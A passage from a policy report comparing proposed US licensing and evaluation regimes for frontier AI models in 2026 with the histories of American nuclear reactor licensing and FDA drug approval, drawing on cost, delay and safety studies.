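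The evaluators would be weaker too. They would register with the Commerce Department and would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. But they would certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for their work. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected auditors to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits. The FRONTIER Act also lets developers pay for some of their audits, but an evaluator of the largest companies could lose its licence for poor work.

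Hashim, who writes for the AI policy publication Transformer, concludes that the draft would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under current law, partly because of preemption. The draft would override state laws on frontier AI, and it would also keep state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. If that wording survived, the main way to stop a model on those grounds would be the slow federal petition.

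Requiring the government to go to court first could stop it from blocking models to punish a company that has annoyed it. Amodei's plan of June 2026 had asked for protection against political favouritism, and Hashim himself describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious" executive branch. But the House bill addresses the same danger with written reasons, a hearing, expiry dates and later review by a court, and it keeps the model off sale in the meantime. In Tamarisk's case, waiting for a court could leave weeks or months in which anyone could buy help with a biological weapon.

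Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act's on security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

### Approval before release and limits on growth, December 2026

Three stronger proposals had been put forward by early December. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and give the government power to block dangerous models.

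The MONITOR Act is the clearest licensing bill. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced it on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. According to Hashim and colleagues, a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organizations would do the evaluations. Under S. 2938, by contrast, Tamarisk had to take part in tests but did not need a favourable decision. The MONITOR Act would require approval only for release, so Tamarisk could still use the model in-house without it.

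The SAFE AI Act covers that earlier stage. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A developer would also be liable when its model harmed third parties through actions nobody intended. Hashim and colleagues use the phrase "licensing regime" only for Schiff's bill. If officials did nothing after the tests, Tamarisk could apparently go ahead under the SAFE AI Act but not under MONITOR.

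The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. None of the other bills has a comparable clause. A bound on inputs might resemble the cap on jumps in training compute that Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023. A bound on capabilities would be harder to obey because capabilities are difficult to forecast.

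CAISI could also demand "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues interpret as the power to effectively ban fully automated AI research. But these powers are optional, so an administration that disliked them could choose not to use them. The company would also specify the bound itself, so much would depend on what CAISI would accept. A later section discusses which of these conditions would change what developers train.

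Hashim and colleagues consider the delay before the bill takes effect its biggest problem. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would begin only after 18 months. If the President signed the bill in March 2027, companies would have until September 2028. The July FRONTIER Act also allowed about 18 months if officials used all their time. They had 180 days to write the rules for evaluators, and the largest developers had a further year to hire one after the first suitable evaluator received its licence.

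Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the third of the December texts, is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent verification organizations and has no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the bill, though Trahan says they are still talking.

None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws, a marked change from July, when members of both parties supported preemption. Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in the statement *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and Maloy said the bill left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. A developer might therefore have to satisfy both a federal regulator and a stricter state.

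| Proposal | Gate | Evaluator | Ground for refusing or blocking | Sanction | State laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Licence; stage unclear | Developer, with audits by an independent body | None stated | Enforcement by the body; private lawsuits | No preemption | Outline, September 2023 |
| S. 2938 | Release, for those who do not take part | Energy Department | None; no pass mark | At least $1 million a day | No preemption | Introduced September 2025 |
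| FRONTIER Act | None; emergency orders | Licensed private evaluators | Imminent catastrophic risk (July text) | Up to $10 million a day for defying an order (July text) | July: overrides some; December: keeps stronger ones | Introduced July 2026; revised by December |
| Anthropic's draft | None; court orders | Self-certified private evaluators | Imminent risk of over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Court order against the model | Overrides frontier AI laws | Leaked October 2026; under revision |
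| SAFE AI Act | Tests before internal use and release | Government staff inside companies | Unacceptable danger | Civil penalties; liability for harm | Keeps stronger ones | Discussion draft, December 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | Release | Private evaluators | Danger, as the regulator judges it | No lawful release without approval | Keeps stronger ones | Announced 3 December 2026 |

### The route to a vote

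Senate leaders have been negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a September Reuters report on talks between the majority leader, John Thune, the Commerce Committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They were considering requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Their bill would override state AI laws, which puts it closer to the July FRONTIER Act than to the December texts. They had published no text by mid-September. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying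 he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act one month before that date. Democrats will control the next Congress, which should help the December bills, since most of their sponsors are Democrats. But President Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in both houses. Maloy is the only Republican among the sponsors of the three December texts.

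## Did nuclear licensing slow the building of reactors?

Opponents of licensing can use Senator Graham's 2023 comparison with nuclear power at least as well as supporters can. American utilities ordered 144 reactors between 1970 and 1974, but only seven in the next two years. After 1979 they didn't start building a new one for about three decades. Licensing did make reactors slower and more expensive to build, mainly because the rules kept changing during construction. But utilities had other reasons to stop ordering reactors, which probably mattered more.

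### From two licences to one

For most of the industry's history, a utility needed two licences for each reactor. The first was a construction permit, issued by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) until the NRC took over licensing in 1975. The agency's staff and an expert advisory committee reviewed the preliminary design. A licensing board then held a hearing, where towns, states and environmental groups could object. With the permit, the utility could start building. It applied for an operating licence when the design was close to final, and the agency reviewed that application during construction.

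A utility needs the construction permit before it makes its main investment, so waiting for the permit is relatively cheap. Suppose a utility that borrows at 8 percent has spent $20 million on site studies and design. Each year of waiting costs it $1.6 million in interest. If the agency instead held up the finished plant, on which the utility had spent $1 billion, a year's delay would cost $80 million in interest, and the utility would have to get the plant's electricity elsewhere. A licence for the training run is the closest equivalent to a construction permit among the possible AI licences.

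Under the two-step system, a utility started building before it knew every rule the plant would have to meet. The regulator could impose new requirements on a plant that was under construction or already licensed, which is called backfitting. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned a room that held the cables for several safety systems meant to back each other up. The NRC then required separate rooms for such cables. A utility still designing its plant could comply by changing the drawings, but one with a half-built plant might have to tear out finished work. *Nuclear Power in the Context of Climate Change* (Kemp and Van Doren 2022), a working paper from the libertarian Cato Institute, describes a decades-long fight over whether the new fire rules were worth their cost.

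The NRC tried to fix this in 1989 with a combined licence. The reactor's manufacturer gets the design approved, the utility gets the site approved, and one licence covers construction and operation, as long as the plant matches the approved design. This settles most disputes before construction begins, but it also makes small departures from the plan expensive. In 2012 the NRC found that reinforcing steel in the foundation of a new reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia did not match the approved design. Working out a remedy and getting it approved took six months.

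### Orders, waits and cancellations

Montgomery and Quirk (1978), in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, compiled the industry's early record from government data. The table gives their figures for the years around the boom. "At least" marks averages that include applications still pending in September 1976.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Average months to a construction permit, for applications filed that year |
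|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 7 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 1966 | 21 | 0 | 11.9 |
| 1967 | 31 | 0 | 13.5 |
| 1968 | 16 | 0 | 27.2 |
| 1969 | 8 | 0 | 23.5 |
| 1970 | 15 | 1 | 38.4 |
| 1971 | 21 | 1 | at least 37.5 |
| 1972 | 38 | 5 | 29.3 |
| 1973 | 37 | 5 | at least 25.5 |
| 1974 | 33 | 11 | at least 26.2 |
| 1975 | 4 | 6 | – |
| 1976 | 3 | 10 | – |

The wait doubled for applications filed in 1968, before environmental reviews had become part of licensing. Utilities had ordered 52 reactors in 1966 and 1967, twice as many as in the previous 11 years combined, and the AEC could not keep up. In 1966 it could process an entire uncontested application in ten months or less. By 1970 its staff and advisory committee needed a year and a half or more just to prepare for the hearing.

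Objectors also lengthened the wait, but they do not explain most of the increase. Uncontested applications filed in 1966 took about 9 months on average, while those filed in 1970 took 28 months. Contested applications filed in 1970 took 41 months. Only three of the 1970 applications were uncontested, so the comparison is rough. Montgomery and Quirk knew of no case in which a licensing board had refused a licence because of objectors. The objectors succeeded mainly in adding delay and in persuading Congress and the courts to widen the reviews.

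Their biggest success came in July 1971. In a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court ruled that the AEC had to consider all of a plant's environmental effects before issuing either licence. The AEC then required new environmental statements for every plant that was not yet operating. By October 1972, according to the trade magazine *Electrical World*, 48 plants had suffered construction delays. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* cites a count of 88 reactors that the ruling affected during permitting, construction or licensing.

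Cost estimates rose faster after the ruling. For reactors ordered in 1967, utilities' average estimate rose from $148 per kilowatt of capacity in January 1968 to $194 in January 1971 and $319 in January 1973. The later averages cover only plants that were still unfinished, so they overrepresent troubled plants.

Even so, utilities ordered far more reactors in the two years after Calvert Cliffs than in the two years before. New air-quality rules had made coal plants less attractive, and coal was getting more expensive. Orders collapsed only after 1974, when rising energy prices and a recession slowed the growth of electricity demand and many utilities had trouble raising money. *Electrical World* estimated that 36 percent of the reactors under construction were delayed during 1974. In most of those cases the utility itself had ordered the delay, which averaged two years, so faster licensing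 would not have prevented it.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened in March 1979, four years after orders for new reactors had all but stopped. One reactor partly melted down, with negligible effects on health, and the NRC tightened its rules. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) point out in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* that 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations happened before the accident.

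The Three Mile Island accident did raise costs and cause delays for plants then under construction. Pielke reports that reactors finished after the accident had a median construction cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before it, and took 2.2 times as long to build. These figures probably overstate the accident's effect. Plants already in trouble were more likely to be unfinished in March 1979, so the later group contains more slow projects regardless of what the NRC did next.

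### How much of the cost came from regulation

The cost of newly completed reactors rose by 136 percent between 1972 and 1976. Montgomery and Quirk estimate that ordinary construction inflation and higher interest rates alone would have raised it by perhaps 60 percent. A reactor finished in 1976 therefore cost nearly 50 percent more than those two factors can explain. Tougher safety and environmental rules, longer licensing, and the shortages of labour and parts that came with rapid growth each account for part of the gap.

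Coal plants are a useful comparison because they faced the same inflation, interest rates and weak demand. According to Multinational Monitor (1986), nuclear plants cost about as much to build as coal plants of the same capacity at the start of the 1970s, and more than 1.5 times as much by the end of the decade. Coal plants had also become more expensive by then because they included pollution controls, so something specific to nuclear power was driving up its costs. Safety regulation is an obvious possible cause, though reactors were also growing larger and more complicated.

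Licensing may have raised costs through delay or through what the regulator required. In 1974, a team led by Irvin Bupp found that reactors that waited longer for a construction permit cost more, while construction time made no significant difference to cost. Bupp suggested that utilities rushed construction to make up for a late permit. He also suggested that a long wait was a sign that the AEC had required many design changes. If the second explanation is better, approving the same changes sooner would have saved little.

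Some older statistical studies attribute most of the increase to regulation. Kemp and Van Doren cite estimates that new and unstable safety rules raised construction costs by 10 to 25 percent a year in the 1970s. Pielke quotes a count showing that official guides to acceptable design and construction increased from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. But wages, interest rates and reactor sizes were also rising in those years, and the number of plants was small. Montgomery and Quirk declined to use elaborate statistical models for reasons like these.

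In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) built up the costs of nuclear plants from their components. They began with 107 American plants and found that each doubling of the number built was associated with a rise of about 115 percent in the cost per unit of capacity, whereas in most industries costs fall with experience.

They then divided the cost of one standard Westinghouse design into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 percent of the increase. Not all of that 72 percent can be attributed to regulation. New safety rules forced engineers to redo their work, but the government database behind the figures also lists inadequate lead times between engineering and construction, and low worker morale.

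Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down the causes in more detail for the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material from escaping in an accident. Its direct cost per unit of capacity more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They calculated how much of the increase came from each physical change, such as thicker walls or slower work, and then assigned those changes to broader causes. Safety staff and inspectors intervening in work on site accounted for about 30 percent. Research and development, which includes new designs, accounted for roughly another 30 percent. Most of the rest came from a decline in construction crews' performance that no regulation had directly required. In a survey at six plants, skilled workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools, materials or another crew to get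 out of the way.

The 30 percent applies only to the building, though people often quote it as regulation's share of nuclear costs. The building's direct costs were only 3 to 4 percent of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987. The researchers used engineering judgement to attribute each change to its causes. They also counted some safety-driven work as research and development because they could not separate it from other design goals, so the full effect of regulation on the building's cost was probably above 30 percent. These figures do not measure how long utilities waited for a licence.

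### France and South Korea

Reactor construction costs rose much more in the United States than in other countries that also license reactors, and in South Korea they fell. This suggests that licensing by itself does not make reactors slow and expensive to build. The comparison comes from a 2016 study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, which the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises. They collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those ever built. They used "overnight" costs, which exclude interest by treating each plant as if it were built in one night. They concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive.

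Koomey and colleagues rejected that conclusion, arguing that overnight costs leave out interest, which is a large part of the price of any project that takes years. This omission is especially serious in a study of licensing, because interest is the main cost of a delay. Eash-Gates and colleagues report that interest made up about 35 percent of the total cost of American plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65 percent for those begun a decade later.

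They also objected that the French figures left out €10 billion of engineering and other costs, and that the South Korean ones came from the national utility without an independent audit. By their reading, South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs had fallen in the modern era, and costs in almost all the others had risen since the 1970s. The Breakthrough Institute now offers the data for download, which addresses their complaint about secrecy but not the lack of an audit.

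The critics are right that rising costs were common, but construction times, which are easier to check, differed greatly between countries. France usually took 65 to 90 months to build each reactor in its main series, by Pielke's account, while American plants begun in the 1970s often took more than 150. South Korea built many of its reactors in 50 to 58 months, and its costs fell by about 40 percent between its first reactor and its most recent ones. Some later reactors took 72 to 79 months, partly because of a scandal over safety certificates for parts, so there is reason to be careful about treating South Korea's speed as a pure success.

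Both countries had a single national utility that built the same design repeatedly. The United States had many utilities and four main reactor manufacturers, and almost every plant was different. The lack of standard designs cannot be the whole explanation, because Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose within each of the four most widely built American designs. Even plants with the same reactor model had different sites and workforces, and the rules changed from one plant to the next.

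The comparison shows that a country can require licences and still build reactors quickly, but not how much France and South Korea gained from stable rules and how much from having one experienced builder.

### Licences that nobody used

The combined licence gave utilities most of what they had asked for, but they still built few reactors. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC issued combined licences for 14 reactors, and utilities have finished two of them, both at Vogtle.

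Regulation caused some of Vogtle's problems. The NRC had approved its Westinghouse reactor design in 2005, but in 2009 the agency began requiring new reactors to withstand the impact of a large airliner, and Westinghouse had to revise the design. Construction then went badly for other reasons. The contracts allowed about three years for each reactor, but the first took ten. Pielke cites a Department of Energy report that attributes these problems to unfinished engineering at the start, late deliveries, inexperienced workers and components that failed 40 to 80 percent of their tests. The two reactors cost about $35 billion, compared with an original estimate of $14 billion.

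V.C. Summer in South Carolina had the same reactor design and the same kind of licence as Vogtle. Its owners gave up in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Kemp and Van Doren attribute the different outcomes to money, since Vogtle had more than $8 billion in federal loan guarantees and Summer had none.

Pielke wants Congress to require the NRC to find a substantial hazard before it changes a design during construction. The NRC's own rule already does part of this. Since 1985, the agency has generally had to show that a backfit would make a plant substantially safer and be worth its cost, unless the plant needs the backfit to provide adequate protection.

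### What NuScale's review cost

NuScale, an Oregon company, designed a small reactor that factories could produce in 50-megawatt modules. It applied for design certification at the end of 2016. The NRC accepted the application in March 2017, finished its safety evaluation in August 2020 and issued the final certification in January 2023, six years after NuScale applied. The NRC spent most of the last two and a half years turning the approved design into a formal regulation.

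NuScale says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on the application, roughly a year's work for a thousand people. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the company reported that the first of the review's six phases took 115,000 hours of the agency's time. At the hourly rate at the time, about $270, that comes to $31 million. NuScale expected the other five phases together to take less work than the first. If that was right, the fees came to no more than about $62 million, or an eighth of the $500 million.

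Most of the money therefore went to producing the evidence. NuScale would have needed to do some of that work even without licensing, since any sensible buyer would also want proof that the cooling system worked. Nobody outside the company can say how much of it NuScale would have skipped if the law had allowed it.

Certification did not lead to a plant, and NuScale had to apply again because its first customers, a group of utilities based in Utah, wanted 77-megawatt modules. In January 2023 the expected price of electricity from their plant rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, and that November they cancelled it because too few utilities had agreed to buy the power. The NRC approved the larger module in May 2025, 18 months after the cancellation. The review took less than two years, helped by reviewers' familiarity with the design.

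### Faster reviews since 2024

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to speed up the NRC. The act cut hourly fees for companies developing advanced reactors and required the agency to add efficiency to its mission statement. It also set a 25-month limit for decisions on some combined licences, where the NRC already knew the design and the site had hosted a reactor. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to adopt an 18-month limit for any application to build and operate a new reactor. The order also called for caps on the fees the agency could charge for each review, so that slow reviews would cost the NRC money.

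The NRC has since met such deadlines. In September 2026 it gave the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, a permit to build a 300-megawatt reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee. The review took 14 months, four fewer than planned, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026). The AEC took about as long to review applications from 1967, and nearly three times as long for those from 1970.

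In November the NRC issued a construction permit for Long Mott, a plant of four gas-cooled reactors in Texas, on an 18-month schedule. It was the agency's third construction permit for an advanced reactor that year, as Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026) reports. The NRC had never before approved a reactor that refuels while running, so repetition alone does not explain the speed.

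These reviews are strong evidence that an agency can cut its waiting times by half or more when elected officials insist, but weaker evidence that it can shorten the whole licensing process. TVA had held an early permit for the Clinch River site since 2019, so the NRC had done part of the work before the 14-month review began. Both projects are using the older two-step system and will still need operating licences before they load fuel. Neither plant has been built, so nobody can yet tell whether the faster reviews missed anything.

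A company that receives a permit must also decide whether to build. The Long Mott plant would mainly supply steam to a Dow chemical works. On the day the NRC approved the plant, Dow said the permit was not a final decision to go ahead, according to the journalist Simon August (2026) in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump*.

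## Did drug approval slow the development of new medicines?

American drug regulation slowed new medicines after 1962, when Congress began to require proof that a drug works. The most careful early study estimated that stricter rules roughly doubled the cost of each new drug within a decade. Most of the extra time went into producing evidence rather than waiting for officials to read it. Congress later paid for more reviewers and set them deadlines, which cut the wait by more than half.

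### Permission to experiment and permission to sell

A company that wants to sell a new drug first tests it in the laboratory and on animals. It then applies to the FDA to begin human trials, submitting the animal results and a trial plan. The trials can begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless it objects (FDA 2001), so an understaffed FDA cannot delay the first trial merely by being slow.

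If the agency does object, it imposes a clinical hold, an order that delays a trial or suspends one already under way. The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds. The agency can stop a first trial if it would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk, if the doctors running it are unqualified, or if the application leaves out information needed to judge the danger. It can stop a later trial for the same reasons, or if the design is clearly too weak to answer the question. During a hold the company may not recruit anyone, and patients already in the trial normally have to stop taking the drug. Once the company has answered every objection, the FDA has 30 days to review the answers, but the trial cannot start or resume until the agency lifts the hold.

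Trials usually have three phases. Phase 1 tests the drug in a few dozen people, often healthy ones, to find a safe dose. Phase 2 tests it in up to several hundred patients for signs that it works. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and supplies most of the safety data. According to the FDA, 25 to 30 percent of drugs get past phase 3. The company then files a marketing application and may not sell the drug until the agency approves it.

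The FDA therefore controls the experiments as well as the sale. Gary Marcus's FDA-like plan for AI copied only the last of these steps.

### The law of 1962

The 1938 drug law required companies to show only that a drug was safe, and gave the FDA 60 days to object. Then thalidomide, a sedative popular in West Germany and Britain, caused thousands of babies to be born with malformed limbs. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking its distributor for more data. Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver–Harris amendments, which required evidence that a drug was effective as well as safe, gave the FDA power over human trials and advertising claims, and effectively ended automatic approval after 60 days. The requirement to prove effectiveness did most to increase testing, but it had little to do with the thalidomide scandal, which was about safety.

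The number of new drugs fell immediately. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas counted new chemical entities, drugs whose active compound nobody has sold before.

| Period | New chemical entities in the US | Average yearly sales of each | Share of all prescription drug sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–1961 | 233 | $1.7 million | 20.0% |
| 1962–1966 | 93 | $2.7 million | 8.6% |
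| 1967–1971 | 76 | $3.2 million | 5.5% |

The FDA's average review time for a new drug rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. According to the best estimates Grabowski and colleagues could find, the average time between spending on research and introducing the resulting drug grew from 2.5 years in the early 1950s to 8 years in the early 1970s. The longer review accounts for less than a third of that increase.

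### Peltzman's estimate

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known study of the amendments in 1973. He assumed that companies develop new drugs in response to demand, which he measured using data such as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. He fitted a model to the years 1948 to 1962 and used it to predict how many new drugs would have appeared afterwards without the amendments. Companies introduced about 42 new chemical entities a year between 1951 and 1962 and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970, and Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

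According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic magazine profile, he also estimated that the amendments doubled the cost of developing a drug and cost consumers $50 million a year by reducing competition between drugs. He put the cost of the sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented at a further $300 million to $400 million a year, after allowing for the law's benefits.

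An obvious weakness of Peltzman's model is that it omits the supply of new drugs, so it counts any change in supply after 1962 as an effect of the law. Grabowski and colleagues list several such changes. Chemists had made many easy discoveries in the 1950s and may have been running out of them. Toxicology had improved, and companies might have adopted the more expensive tests anyway to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. To the extent that they would have, the new rules added only paperwork. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers. The economist Stanley Lebergott told the Senate that the number of adventurous new drugs would have fallen even if the FDA's whole staff had stopped work for a couple of years.

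Another economist, Martin Baily, tried to separate the effect of regulation from the effect of easy discoveries running out. His figures implied that regulation alone had made each new drug 3.8 times as expensive, and that the lack of easy discoveries also mattered. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data to his model, the second effect almost disappeared, so American data alone were not enough to separate the two causes.

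### The comparison with Britain

Britain is a useful comparison because its companies faced the same science and the same scandal under milder rules. In 1963 Britain began reviewing the safety of new drugs before sale, but it did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. Grabowski and colleagues compared how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced at home for each dollar of earlier research. The table shows their figures converted to research spending per new drug, in 1963 dollars. The amounts are too high because they include research on things like new dosage forms, but the trends are comparable.

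| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | $4.3 million | $2.5 million |
| 1962–66 | $19 million | $4.3 million |
| 1966–70 | $26 million | $6.9 million |
| 1970–74 | $34 million | $16 million |

By the late 1960s the cost of a new drug had risen sixfold in the United States and nearly threefold in Britain. If American costs would have risen only as much as British costs without the amendments, the amendments roughly doubled the American cost. More elaborate calculations gave a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, over a third of the total increase. Thomas, one of the three economists, later found that small companies suffered most.

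This result is more believable than Peltzman's, and it is probably somewhat low. British companies also designed drugs for the American market, so American rules raised their costs too, and the method treats that increase as unrelated to regulation. The result could also be too high. The British figures include only two years before 1962, and if thalidomide scared American doctors and companies more than British ones, the comparison would wrongly attribute the effects of their caution to the FDA. But the timing supports the economists' conclusion. The American cost jumped right after 1962, while the British cost climbed steadily until Britain began to require proof of effectiveness in 1971, and then more than doubled.

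William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the drugs that doctors could prescribe in Britain and the United States. Between 1962 and 1971, nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. Among the drugs that reached both countries, about twice as many arrived first in Britain as in the United States. Critics of the FDA called this the "drug lag".

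A lag can also protect patients. British doctors prescribed practolol, a heart drug, from 1970 until the mid-1970s, when its maker withdrew it from general use because it had damaged some patients' eyes. It never went on general sale in the United States.

### Fewer drugs, or fewer useful drugs?

The FDA first defended itself by arguing that the drugs lost were unimportant. In 1974 its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, argued that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Experts did not agree on which drugs were important, but most of their lists, including an earlier one from the FDA, showed a decline. Average sales per new drug rose, as the first table shows, but the whole market more than doubled over the same period, so the typical new drug sold no better relative to the market as a whole.

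Peltzman had tested the same defence, reasoning that if the amendments had mainly kept out useless drugs, the share of useless ones among new drugs should have fallen. The ratings he used, from hospitals, state welfare agencies' panels and the American Medical Association, suggested that fewer than 10 percent of new drugs were ineffective both before and after 1962. The amendments also made the FDA re-examine drugs approved since 1938, and by 1984 this much larger review had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Many of those were combinations of older ingredients, which Peltzman's figure for new chemical entities leaves out. The law therefore removed a lot of useless medicine from pharmacies, though probably not by screening out new compounds.

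The number of new drugs is a poor measure of their benefit to health, because a few drugs do most of the good. *Special FDA designations for drug development* cites a comparison of drugs that the FDA reviewed on its standard track with those on its priority track, which is mainly for significant improvements. The median priority drug added the equivalent of 0.175 years of healthy life per patient, or about two months. The median standard drug added 0.007 years, or less than three days, so losing ten typical standard drugs would do less harm than losing one typical priority drug.

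The recent rise in approvals calls for the same caution. The FDA approved about 23 new drugs a year before the 1992 law on user fees and 45 a year from mid-2012 to 2022, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024). More than half of all approvals since 1980 went through special routes that do not require a drug to be better than existing treatments or to serve an unmet need.

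### What user fees bought

By the late 1980s the FDA did not have enough money to keep up with applications, and a backlog built up. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the agency charge companies for reviews. The application fee started at $100,000 and reached about $2.4 million by 2016. In return, the FDA promised to finish nine out of ten reviews within six months for priority drugs and twelve months (later ten) for the rest. If it failed, it risked losing the fees that paid many of its reviewers. The staff of its drug centre grew from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005.

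Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues found that the median time from a company's first marketing application to approval fell from 26.6 months before the law to 18.5 months in its first five years, 12.2 months in the next five and 8.1 months in 2017 to 2022. The drug lag had also reversed by 1998. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians, reports that 60 percent of new drugs reached the United States first that year, up from 2 or 3 percent in the 1980s.

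The 1992 law did not lower the standard of evidence, so much of the earlier wait must have been time in a queue. The NRC's recent reactor reviews suggest the same. But the law introduced both money and deadlines, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Other changes helped too. From 1992 the FDA could approve some drugs for serious diseases based on indirect signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and since 1997 it has been able to accept one good trial with supporting evidence where it used to require two.

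### Did the deadlines make drugs less safe?

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has since written with Carson Ezell about an FDA for AI, led the main study of the deadlines. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) examined 1,034 drugs approved since 1950. After 1992, the FDA was eight times as likely to approve a pending priority drug in the sixth month, just before the deadline, as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had dropped nearly twelvefold. Before the 1992 law, approvals had not bunched in the sixth month.

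Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later getting a new "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with other drugs. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the deadline left reviewers too little time to settle the warnings on the label and plan how to manage the risks.

The FDA disputed this work from the start. After the agency found errors in an earlier version, Carpenter published corrected figures for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe safety problems. The figure for the 226 other drugs was 5 percent, according to Fierce Healthcare. These percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a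 few corrections could change the result a great deal. In *Time Enough for Safety*, a reply to the later paper, FDA staff members Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli found more data errors and missing explanatory factors. They wrote that the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant once these were fixed.

Reviewers can approve easy drugs early, so the drugs approved near the deadline may also be more difficult ones, which would have more problems later even if nobody hurried. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for a drug's disease, novelty and priority status, but these adjustments cannot capture everything a reviewer worries about.

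Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly avoided this problem by studying when in the year drugs were approved. About 20 percent of approvals come in December, as reviewers finish pending work before the holidays, and those drugs have more adverse effects afterwards. How difficult a drug is to review has no obvious connection with the time of year, although companies have some control over when they apply. Together, the studies make it likely that rushing at the end of a review does some harm, but they do not establish how much.

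The benefit of faster access to good drugs could outweigh the harm from any bad drugs that deadlines let through. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that the user-fee law saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety at no more than about 56,000 years, which they called an extreme upper bound.

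Even the extreme estimate of losses was too low to cover Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 until 2004. The figure for losses relies on voluntary reports of side effects to the FDA, which implied about 1,300 deaths from Vioxx. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues used a health insurer's records instead and estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks. If 44 percent of those were fatal, as they thought, and each death took away 16 years of life, Vioxx alone caused the loss of more than 600,000 years. Another FDA official dismissed the estimate as a mathematical model full of assumptions. No one knows whether a slower review would have caught the problem, but one mistake with a widely used drug can outweigh the benefits of years of faster approvals.

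### Why officials prefer delay

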